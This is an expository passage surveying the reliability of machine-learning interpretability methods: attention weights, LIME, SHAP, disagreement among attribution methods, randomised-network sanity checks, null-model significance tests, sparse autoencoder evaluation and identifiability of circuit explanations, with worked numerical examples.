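"Attention is not not Explanation" replaced the search over individual texts with an adversary, a second network trained to match the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. The difference was measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most about 0.693. How freely attention could vary depended on the task. For full film reviews, the adversary reached a divergence of 0.691 with an F1 score of 0.888, compared with 0.906 when its training did not reward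 divergence. For diabetes, a similar divergence reduced the F1 score from 0.779 to 0.645.

Their last test used a network that sees each word without its context. They made it combine the words using weights from somewhere else, and measured how well it then did the task.

| Task | Recurrent network, learned weights | Recurrent network, equal weights | Context-free network, equal weights | Context-free network, recurrent network's weights | Context-free network, adversary's weights |
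|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews, full text | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The original weights helped the context-free network on all four tasks. They helped far more than the adversary's weights on every task except anaemia, where the adversary had stayed closer to the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter inferred that trained attention captures something meaningful about which words matter for the task. That inference is reasonable, but it concerns the relationship between words and labels, and doesn't show that the recurrent network relied on those words. The adversary's weights may also describe the adversary accurately, if its hidden states moved information about "waste" to the position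 of another word. A context-free network could not use such weights.

Retraining also made the test different from Jain and Wallace's, which kept one model's parameters fixed. The adversary and the eight reseeded models are separate networks, so their heat maps might differ and all be right.

Later work has mostly tried to measure faithfulness instead of arguing from the existence of alternatives. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith deleted words in order of importance and recorded how soon the model's decision flipped. Rankings that combined each attention weight with its gradient identified the important words better than attention weights alone. Similar results exist for transformers, the newer architecture behind today's language models, which runs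 many attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), some heads that put high weights on neighbouring words were among the least important when researchers removed them.

The general question remains open. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the early studies mostly used classifiers, not models that generate text. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why the faithfulness of attention matters when other methods already exist to measure the importance of inputs.

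### Why LIME gives different answers when it is rerun

LIME can score the input features of any model that an analyst can query. It makes many altered copies of the input and runs the model on each one. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the importance scores. Because LIME makes the copies at random, two runs fit the formula to different data.

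A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model has two inputs, each either +1 or −1, and its output is

f = 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + x₁x₂

An analyst wants to explain the output when both inputs are +1. In this simplified example, LIME sets each input to +1 or −1 with equal chance and weights all the copies equally. With unlimited copies, the best linear fit has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.4, so x₁ ranks first. With n copies, each coefficient has a random error of about 1/√n. At 100 copies, the error is about 0.1, as large as the gap between the coefficients. About one run in four ranks x₂ first, and two runs give opposite rankings more than a third of the time. At 1,000 copies, only about one run in 80 ranks x₂ first, and at 10,000 practically none do.

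When scores change between runs because each run draws different random copies of the input, the difference is estimation error, and the remedy is to draw more copies until the scores stop changing. Halving the error takes four times as many copies, so two inputs with nearly equal scores may keep swapping ranks long after the other scores have settled. An analyst who reports the top three inputs should therefore also report the gap between the third and fourth scores.

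The random error in the example arises because the linear formula can't represent the term x₁x₂, and each random set of copies leaves a different part of that term in the coefficients. The data contain no noise, since the model always gives the same output for the same input. If the model were exactly linear, any adequate set of copies would give the same coefficients. Unstable LIME scores can therefore indicate that the linear formula fits badly.

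More copies do not improve the fit, and even with unlimited copies, the formula accounts for only 29% of the variance in the model's output. It implies that changing x₁ from +1 to −1 would lower the output by 1.0, but the output falls by 3.0. An analyst could find this error by comparing the formula's predictions with the model's outputs, but would miss it by checking only whether the runs agreed.

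### Two versions of the Shapley value

SHAP, the other widely used scoring tool, scores a model's inputs with Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If the inputs are revealed one at a time, each can change the model's expected output. An input's Shapley value is the average change it causes over every possible order of revealing the inputs. The values add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output.

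The definition does not specify how to calculate the model's expected output when some inputs are hidden. The interventional version draws the hidden inputs from their overall distribution, regardless of the revealed inputs. The conditional version draws them from cases that match the revealed inputs. The two versions give the same values if the inputs are independent, but they can differ greatly if the inputs are correlated.

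Let x₁ be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let x₂ always equal x₁, and let the model output x₁. Suppose both inputs are 1. The expected outputs are as follows.

| Inputs revealed | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In both versions, if x₁ comes first, it raises the expected output by 0.5 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, the interventional version still gives the 0.5 to x₁, because setting x₂ does not change the expected output. In the conditional version, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so x₂ gets the 0.5 and x₁ gets nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0 in the interventional version, and 0.25 each in the conditional version.

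Neither calculation involves sampling, so each gives the same scores on every run. Both sets of scores are correct, but they answer different questions. The interventional scores describe how the output responds when someone changes one input and leaves the others alone. The conditional scores describe how much an observer can learn about the output from each input. Suppose x₁ is an applicant's district and x₂ is their ethnic group. A developer who wants to know whether the model uses ethnicity needs the interventional score, which is 0. An investigator concerned about indirect discrimination has reason to want the conditional score, because an applicant's ethnicity predicts the decision.

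Each version can also mislead people in its own way. The conditional version gives credit to x₂, which the model never uses, and a reader may take this as evidence that the model uses it. The conditional scores depend only on how the model behaves on cases that occur. Models that output x₁, x₂ or their average would behave identically on these data, so they would all get conditional scores of 0.25 and 0.25. The interventional version gives these models different scores (0.5 and 0, 0 and 0.5, and 0.25 and 0.25, respectively), but it requires running them on combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. We may learn little about how a complicated model treats real applicants from its output for an impossible one.

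A report that gives Shapley values is incomplete unless it names the version. If it gives scores of 0.25 and 0.25, a reader can't tell whether the model uses both inputs or only one.

### How often popular methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one explanation method on a prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. They judged disagreement by whether the methods picked the same top inputs, ranked them in the same order, and showed each input pushing the prediction in the same direction. They did not count differences in the scores themselves, because LIME and SHAP report different quantities.

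Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires a shared input to have the same position in both lists, sign agreement requires it to have the same direction, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures are the rank correlation over a chosen set of inputs and the share of input pairs that both explanations rank in the same order.

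Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works on any model) and four based on gradients. The models worked on four datasets, covering criminal defendants, German credit applicants, news sentences and photographs. For methods that draw samples, they increased the sample size until the scores stopped changing much, or used far more samples than usually recommended. The defendants' records had only seven inputs, so KernelSHAP could use all 128 subsets of them to compute the Shapley values exactly. Sampling noise can therefore explain little of the disagreement they found.

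On a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several of the cases. On the news sentences, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between their scores for whole regions. Two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a rank correlation of only 0.001.

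Some of these measures are hard to interpret without comparing them with chance. For the defendants, Krishna and colleagues looked at the top five of seven inputs. Two such lists must share at least three inputs, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average 0.71. Random lists would put only about one input in seven in the same position, so we should expect rank agreement to be lower than feature agreement, as it was. Explanations disagreed more on the dataset with 20 inputs than on the one with seven, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is partly because there are more possible rankings.

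Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the input value, agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients along a path from a baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. But the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other.

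Gradients and Gradient × Input can rank features differently even for a linear model. Suppose a hospital adds 3 points to a patient's risk score for each earlier admission and 1 point for each medicine the patient takes. For a patient with one earlier admission and ten medicines, the gradients are 3 and 1, which ranks admissions first, while Gradient × Input gives 3 and 10, which ranks medicines first. Both rankings are correct, because one more admission would raise the score by more than one more medicine would, but medicines contribute more to the patient's current score. An analyst who compared only the ranks would see complete disagreement.

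Krishna and colleagues give a different reason why disagreement tends to grow with a model's complexity. They suggest that the true explanation of a complex model is harder to recover, so methods produce different false ones. That may happen, but it assumes that the methods are meant to measure the same thing. The hospital's model is very simple, and its two rankings still differ.

Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 participants, from universities and companies, pairs of explanations for the same prediction about a defendant. In 68% of the responses, participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement and had KernelSHAP as an option, they chose it 66.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for Gradient × Input. Common reasons for choosing a method were that it had better theory or was more recent, that its explanation matched their intuition,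 or that LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tabular data. People who choose the explanation that matches their intuition could miss the errors that an explanation is supposed to reveal.

Krishna and colleagues report that, among the 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements in practice, 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving them. Half of these participants had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and another 36% did not know what to do. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but none of the common answers involved asking what each method had measured.

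In a larger study, *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) tested whether importance scores stay stable when the training data changes. They repeatedly split tabular datasets into new training and test sets, refitted the models, and compared the scores. The scores were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions. More accurate models did not have more stable scores, and no method was consistently the most stable. These results matter to a scientist who wants to learn which genes or risk factors are important in general. They are weaker evidence about reliability on one fixed model, because each new training set produces a new model. The study also left out LIME and scored features over whole datasets, not for single predictions.

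### One model, several neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes many of these methods, including all six compared by Krishna and colleagues, in the same way. Each method approximates the complicated model near a given input with a simple model, usually a linear one. The methods differ in which points they count as near the input (the neighbourhood) and in how they measure the error of the approximation.

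Suppose a model predicts a drug's benefit as 4z − 3z², where z is the dose, from 0 (no drug) to 1 (the full dose). The predicted benefit peaks at two thirds of the full dose. A doctor asks how the dose affected the prediction for a patient on the full dose. The gradient there is −2, so a slightly lower dose would be better. Integrated Gradients, with no drug as the baseline, gives the dose a score of +1, because the full dose is better than none. LIME could give either answer. Its slope is about −2 if it fits a line to doses very close to 1, and +1 if it fits the line evenly to all doses from 0 to 1.

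More samples would make each line more precise, but wouldn't bring the slopes closer together. The width of the neighbourhood is a setting, which here determines whether the doctor learns about small adjustments or about the drug as a whole. Han and colleagues prove that no single method can give the best approximation in every neighbourhood. The doctor has to settle the question before choosing a neighbourhood, because the right neighbourhood depends on the question. For example, a doctor considering a slightly lower dose needs an approximation that is accurate near the full dose.

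This account doesn't justify every disagreement. After stating the neighbourhood, an analyst can run the model at new points inside it and compare the outputs with those of the simple imitation. If two methods are meant to describe the same neighbourhood by the same measure of error and still disagree, one fits worse than the other, unless the fits are tied. Every linear imitation may also fit poorly, as happened with the term x₁x₂.

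### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a user can learn about a model's behaviour from scores like these. Their best-known result covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem concerns using the scores alone to answer questions about how the output would respond to changes near the input. When the model could be any of a sufficiently rich class, no rule for doing this can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

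In the drug example, the dose z is the only input, so completeness requires its score to equal the output for the full dose minus the output for no drug. That score is 1 − 0 = 1 whether the model predicts a benefit of 4z − 3z² or a benefit of z. The score is the same even though a dose slightly below the full one raises the predicted benefit in the first model and reduces it in the second. Running the method again, with more samples or without sampling, would not help.

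The theorem is about the worst case over a class of models. Scores may still be informative for the models people actually train, but anyone who relies on this has to show it. The theorem does not cover methods that lack completeness, such as the plain gradient, which does show how the output responds to small changes. If the model is known to be linear, the scores and the input values are enough to work out how the output will respond. The score of 1 is still correct, since the full dose is better than none by that amount.

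It also doesn't affect direct testing. The doctor can run the model at a dose of 0.9, where it predicts a benefit of 1.17. A few well-chosen queries may answer such a specific question about a model better than any importance score.

### Training models so that explanations agree

Developers could try to prevent conflicting explanations during training. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks both to be accurate and to give similar scores under plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. A setting controls how much weight agreement gets relative to accuracy.

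The training increased agreement, including between methods it had not used. On housing data from California, the share of pairs of input features that plain gradients and Integrated Gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell as agreement rose, by less than two percentage points in one example on electricity data, but the networks remained more accurate than linear models.

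Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the training had made the scores agree by making them uninformative. They added random inputs with no predictive value and counted how often at least one appeared among the top five. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate was 11.8% with ordinary training and 9.1% with the new training, while random scores would give a rate above 98%. For SmoothGrad on data from a bank's marketing campaign, the rate fell from 43.1% to under 1%. This is good evidence that the scores had not become arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they were accurate for the useful inputs, because a method could rank the random inputs low and still score the useful ones inaccurately.

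The networks also became more nearly linear. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the width of the neighbourhood a method uses does not matter. But linearity did not fully explain the improved agreement, because agreement hardly improved when Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks more linear with weight decay, another standard technique.

This kind of training changes the model, so it can't show which explanation of the original model was correct. If it turned the drug model from 4z − 3z² into z, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients would both give the dose a score of 1, and both would describe the new model accurately. But the predicted benefit at two thirds of the full dose would halve, from 1.33 to 0.67, and the model would no longer predict that lowering the full dose slightly increases the benefit. If few patients in the data took such doses, overall accuracy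 might barely fall.

A developer may still have good reason to choose a model that is easier to describe, as some do when they prefer linear models. Schwarzschild and colleagues claim no more than this. They acknowledge that agreement between explanation methods does not by itself make a model more interpretable, but they hope it will make the choice of method matter less.

Agreement is also weak evidence of validity when the methods share a weakness. Some saliency maps, which score the pixels of an image, hardly change when researchers randomise the network's weights, so two of them could agree and still reflect little of what the network learned. LIME and KernelSHAP both query the model on artificial inputs, and Krishna and colleagues note earlier work showing that both can be deliberately fooled. A lender could build a model that detects artificial inputs and makes fair decisions on them,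 but discriminates by race against real applicants. Both tools might then give their highest score to the same harmless feature. An auditor would have a better chance of finding the discrimination by comparing decisions for real applicants who differ in race but in little else.

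## Explanations of randomised networks

A null model, such as a network with random weights, can show whether an explanation method ignores what a network has learned. If the method's result looks just as good on the null model, how good the result looks is no evidence about what the trained network learned.

A famous check of this kind comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) divided a scan of a dead salmon into 8,064 small volumes, called voxels, and tested each for a response to photographs. Sixteen passed a threshold of p < 0.001. Chance alone should produce about eight, and about 130 in a typical brain scan of 130,000 voxels. None of the 16 survived two standard corrections for the number of tests, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25. The study won an Ig Nobel prize, and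 Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how brain researchers think about such corrections.

### Saliency maps of untrained networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied the same idea to heat maps over images. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, one layer after another starting from the output, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In a second test, they trained new networks on the same images with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the labels, so their maps should differ from those of a network that had learned to recognise the images.

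Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight regions of the image. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change when the weights became random. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple algorithm that marks outlines without a network or training data.

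Guided Backpropagation involves no random sampling, so running it twice on the same model and image always gives the same explanation. A developer who reran it as a check would see the same crisp outline of a bird each time, whether or not the network could recognise birds.

Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input gave mixed results. After randomisation, people could still make out the bird in their maps, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives in Gradient × Input because the method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, where black is 0, every background pixel therefore scores 0 whatever the weights are. Maps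 from any two networks will share the digit's outline, so they will look similar to an analyst who compares them by eye.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the images. In a picture of a single object, even a correct map of the trained network may highlight the same object as a random network's map. The paper therefore tests images that contain two objects, with one model trained to recognise a shape and another to recognise a digit. In these tests, the maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from a random network's maps. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed. This shows that Guided Backpropagation's maps can depend on what a model has learned, but its maps from the original experiments are still invalid because they were the same with and without the learned weights.

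Networks that have learned nothing can also produce explanations that agree with each other. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining models of the Earth system, compares explanations of a trained network with those of five randomised copies. The randomised copies' explanations correlated more strongly with each other than with the trained network's. This difference is a good sign for the method, but an analyst who saw only the copies' explanations, and took agreement as evidence that they were correct, would have wrongly trusted them. The copies' explanations had almost no spatial resemblance to the inputs, so their agreement probably came from the shared architecture.

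### Computing a p-value from null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test that works for any interpretability method. It has four steps:

1. Choose a number that measures how well an explanation fits. This could be a probe's accuracy, the closeness with which a circuit reproduces a behaviour, or the correlation between importance scores and the measured effects of changing the inputs.
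2. Apply the method to the trained model and record the fit.
3. Build B null models, apply the same method to each, and record the fit each time.
4. Count the null models that fit at least as well as the trained one, and compute

p = (1 + number of null models that fit at least as well) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on the trained model, and probes on 2 of 20 random networks are at least as accurate. Then p = 3/21, or about 0.14. If none of the 20 is as accurate, p = 1/21, or about 0.048, the smallest value possible with 20 random networks. With 100, the smallest is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

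The added 1 counts the trained model itself. If the trained model were no different from the 20 null models, each of the 21 would be equally likely to fit best, so the trained model would have a 1/21 chance of coming first. Leaving out the 1 would give p = 0, which wrongly implies that this could not happen by chance. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that many software packages make this mistake in a closely related test, and that published p-values are usually too small by about one divided by the number of random draws.

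The test controls false positives for any number of null models, and adding more only allows smaller p-values. Twenty are enough for a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test can take little compute.

An analyst has to repeat the whole procedure on every null model, including any search for good settings. If she tries 50 settings on the trained model and keeps the best, but runs each null model once, the trained model has an unfair advantage. Testing many layers also makes a false positive more likely, as with the salmon. The standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers. The simplest correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by the 12 tests, giving about 0.0042, which no result can reach with fewer than 239 null models. Comparing the trained model's best layer with the best layer of each null model takes less computation, because it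 is a single test and 20 null models are again enough.

### Choosing a null model

Each kind of null model removes something different, and the conclusion depends on what it removes. In a language model, the embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the input tokens (words or parts of words), and the later layers are organised in blocks.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it helps to answer |
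|---|---|---|
| Random values for all weights | The architecture and the input text | Does the fit depend on training at all? |
| Random values for one block, or for all blocks after the embeddings | Everything learned elsewhere | Does the fit depend on what those blocks learned? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Does the fit depend on the particular neurons that the explanation names? |
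| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | Could the method fit labels that have nothing to do with the text? |

Rotating the activations is useless for testing a linear probe. The probe multiplies the activations x by weights w, and if a rotation R turns x into Rx, the weights Rw give the same result, because (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x. The probe can therefore be just as accurate after the rotation, however much the network learned. Rotation is a good test of the claim that one neuron detects French, because after a rotation its activation is a mixture of all the neurons' original activations.

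Shuffled labels test whether a probe has found a real relationship between the activations and the labels. They can't show that training the network created this relationship, since a random network's activations also depend on the text. Adebayo and colleagues' second experiment used shuffled labels to train a new network, whereas this test keeps the network the same and trains only the probe on them.

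A badly chosen null model can make any result look significant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a gradient-based statistic and argues against using re-randomised networks as the null. Their gradients are orders of magnitude larger, so the comparison would mostly detect that the random network was broken. The paper uses random directions instead. Circuit size is also an obvious confounder, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares the circuits it finds with random circuits of the same size.

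A trained network is also never a random draw from a set of untrained ones. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recorded brain responses, therefore calls its random networks a matched reference rather than a permutation null. Comparing the trained models with them shows how much training adds to what the architecture, tokenisation and fitted readout already provide. The size of this gain is often more useful than the p-value, because even a tiny improvement over the random networks can be statistically significant.

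### Probes for sentiment, grammar and geography

*Dead Salmons* reports three experiments with this test, each using 100 null models. In the first, linear probes used BERT's activations, averaged over each sentence, to classify 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer. But they did not do significantly better on any layer than probes on copies of BERT with new random weights.

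A random network can carry information about sentiment. It gives each word an arbitrary set of numbers, but it starts from the same numbers whenever the word appears, so the average over a sentence reflects which words the sentence contains. The probe can then learn from the labelled examples that "waste" is a sign of negative sentiment. In this case the knowledge about sentiment is in the probe, and the network only has to keep different words apart.

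The trained model's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers, and a larger sample of sentences might have made it significant, so the result does not prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

The second experiment used probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, the only layers where the trained model did significantly better than the random ones. The trained model's advantage over the random models was much smaller than its advantage over always guessing the most common label. With 100 random models, no layer's p-value can be below 0.0099, so none could have passed the strict correction for 12 tests, although milder corrections exist.

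*Dead Salmons* warns against concluding that the other layers contain no information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already in the embeddings, since a word like "the" has the same part of speech almost everywhere, and the information survives a pass through random layers. A layer that fails the test shows no detectable gain over a random network of the same design. It may still contain the information, and a later part of the network may use it.

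The third experiment examined a claim that language models learn something like a map of the world. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that the places' names produced in Pythia-160m, a small open model. This time the null models kept the trained embeddings, and only the blocks after them were random. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, accounting for 45% of the variance in the coordinates. R² was about 0.38 after the embeddings passed through all the random blocks. In its final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the null models.

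The gap of 25 standard deviations isn't enough to support the conclusion in *Dead Salmons* that the model eventually encodes space beyond what its embeddings contain. Random blocks degrade the information they receive, so a trained model whose blocks passed the embeddings on unchanged would keep an R² of 0.45 and also beat the null models easily. To show that the later layers add geographical information, a researcher would also have to compare them with the embeddings. The embeddings are also trained, so measuring how much of the 0.45 Pythia learned would require a fully randomised model.

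### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

SAEs produce thousands of features, too many to check by hand, so researchers usually have a language model grade them. The model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then reads passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the feature is active on those tokens. If its judgments are accurate, the feature gets a high auto-interpretability score.

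Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, calculated these scores for SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before training, and versions with random weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared.

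For the largest model, the scores from trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of randomised models about as well as those of trained ones. The overlap was less complete in smaller models, where the random versions scored lower. Earlier work had found a clear difference between trained and random versions of a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues cite a study of models trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is different because its concepts often correspond to rare words, which a random network can preserve, whereas a useful concept in chess need not be rare.

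In the online forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, researchers replied that the grading was at fault rather than SAEs themselves. An SAE trained on a random network still finds features that are active on a single token. These are the easiest to describe, and a grader who knows that a feature responds to "nature" will hardly ever misjudge where it is active. The discussion quotes a check that the AI company Anthropic published in 2023, which used an SAE trained on a random one-layer model. Many of its features responded to single tokens. Others responded in recognisable contexts, such as computer code, but for no reason that Anthropic's researchers could identify.

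Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature active on one token and 3 bits for a feature spread evenly over eight. It rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise. They say that SAEs may well find more in trained networks than in random ones, and that only the average scores fail to show it.

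The two sides therefore disagree less than the comparison with a dead salmon suggests. An auto-interpretability score measures how easy a feature is to describe, which makes it useful for finding features that people can understand. Researchers who report it as evidence that the network learned the feature are claiming more than the score measures, as the null model shows.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE. Each SAE feature has a direction, which is what it adds to the reconstructed activations, and a pattern of activity, which determines when it does so. One version fixed the directions at random values, another let them move only a little from random starting points, and a third fixed the weights that determine the pattern of activity. The rest of the SAE trained as usual on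 Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

| Measure | Fully trained SAEs | SAEs with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's output by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These SAEs are only partly random, and the trained parts could partly make up for the untrained parts. But the small differences in score make it hard to use scores to settle a disagreement. If an SAE has fixed random directions, a second run with new random values will have different directions. Both runs may still score nearly as well as a fully trained SAE, so their high scores do not show that both are valid accounts of what the model represents.

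Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They mixed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time. One common type of SAE accounted for about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. Another type, which allows only a fixed number of active features per example, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as they seem to be in real models, the second type recovered only 43%. Whether an SAE recovers the right features thus depends on its type and on the data, and a good reconstruction score does not show that it has.

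### Null models and conflicting explanations

Suppose two analyses place BERT's learned representation of sentiment in different layers, one in layer 5 and the other in layer 9. In the experiment with film reviews, probes on these layers did no better than probes on the randomised copies. The experiment therefore supports neither answer, so they do not count as two valid solutions. If the question were only which layers a probe can recover sentiment from, both answers would be correct, because probes on every layer did better than guessing.

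An explanation can fit perfectly and still not beat the null models. In the two-component network from the first section, whose output is 1 if either copy of the input is 1, "only A matters" and "only B matters" both fit perfectly. If the network is randomised so that each component either copies the input, reverses it, always gives 0 or always gives 1, there are 16 equally likely combinations. In 14 of them, one component alone reproduces the output perfectly. With many null models, p would be about 0.88, because a perfect one-component explanation is easy to find in a network this small. Larger networks can have this problem too. *Dead Salmons* cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can find matches in random networks.

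Conversely, two explanations can both pass the test and still be incompatible. Suppose the input is a string of ten 0s and 1s, both components copy the whole string, and the output has a 1 wherever either copy has a 1. Either component alone reproduces the output for every input. In the null models, each component turns every input into an arbitrary string of ten digits. One component alone then reproduces the output for only about 6% of inputs, because each digit matches with probability 3/4 and (3/4)^10 ≈ 0.06. Both explanations score well above 100 null models, with p = 0.0099 each.

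Adding more null models would lower both p-values equally, so the explanations would still be tied. To rule out an explanation, the analyst still has to intervene on the trained network by forcing each component in turn to 1s, as in the one-digit version.

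## A small network with thousands of perfect explanations

Null models cannot help researchers choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network far better than they fit a random network. In a large model, nobody knows how many such pairs exist, because there are too many possible explanations to try. In a network with six hidden neurons, researchers can try a large share of them and count how many pass the tests. The count depends on the tests and on what qualifies as an explanation, so both need defining first.

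### Three choices that define the task

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an interpretability task by three choices. The analyst chooses the queries that an explanation has to answer, and how much weight each one gets. A query might ask what the network outputs for a given input, or what it would output if someone forced a particular neuron to 1. She also chooses which explanations are admissible, such as subsets of the network's components. Finally, she chooses a measure D of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's. The error of an explanation e is then

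error(e) = average over queries q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the analyst agreed in advance to ignore.

Familiar scores for linear probes and circuits fit this definition. For a linear probe, each query is about which label goes with some activations, the admissible explanations are linear classifiers, and D counts wrong labels. For a circuit, each query is about what the network outputs when the analyst ablates everything outside the circuit.

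Identifiability depends on the task as well as the network, so one question about a network can have a unique answer while another has a thousand. An analyst can also arrive at a single explanation by considering only a few candidates. *Dead Salmons* allows this as long as she reports the restriction, so that readers can treat the uniqueness as her assumption rather than a finding.

### The two-pathway network in full

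In the two-component network from the first section, the input X is 0 or 1, A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. The admissible explanations are the four possible circuits: {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. Each circuit predicts the output with every component outside it fixed at 0, so forcing one of those components to 0 or 1 doesn't change the prediction.

Suppose the only query is what the network outputs for each input. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all correctly predict that the output equals X. The empty circuit always predicts 0 and is wrong whenever X is 1. These three circuits tie at zero error, so the task is not identifiable.

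The analyst can now add queries that force A or B to a value. The table gives the errors when X is 0 half the time and all five queries have equal weight.

| Query | Network's output | {A} | {B} | {A, B} | Empty circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A forced to 0 | X | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B forced to 0 | X | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
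| B forced to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average error | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

Only {A, B} still answers every query correctly, so the task is now identifiable. A preference for small circuits would have ruled out {A, B} without deciding between {A} and {B}.

Forcing A or B to 0 is an ordinary ablation. The usual test of a circuit ablates only the parts outside it, so it doesn't detect the problem. If only A mattered, ablating A would keep the output at 0, but the network still copies the input through B.

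### Counting explanations in an XOR network

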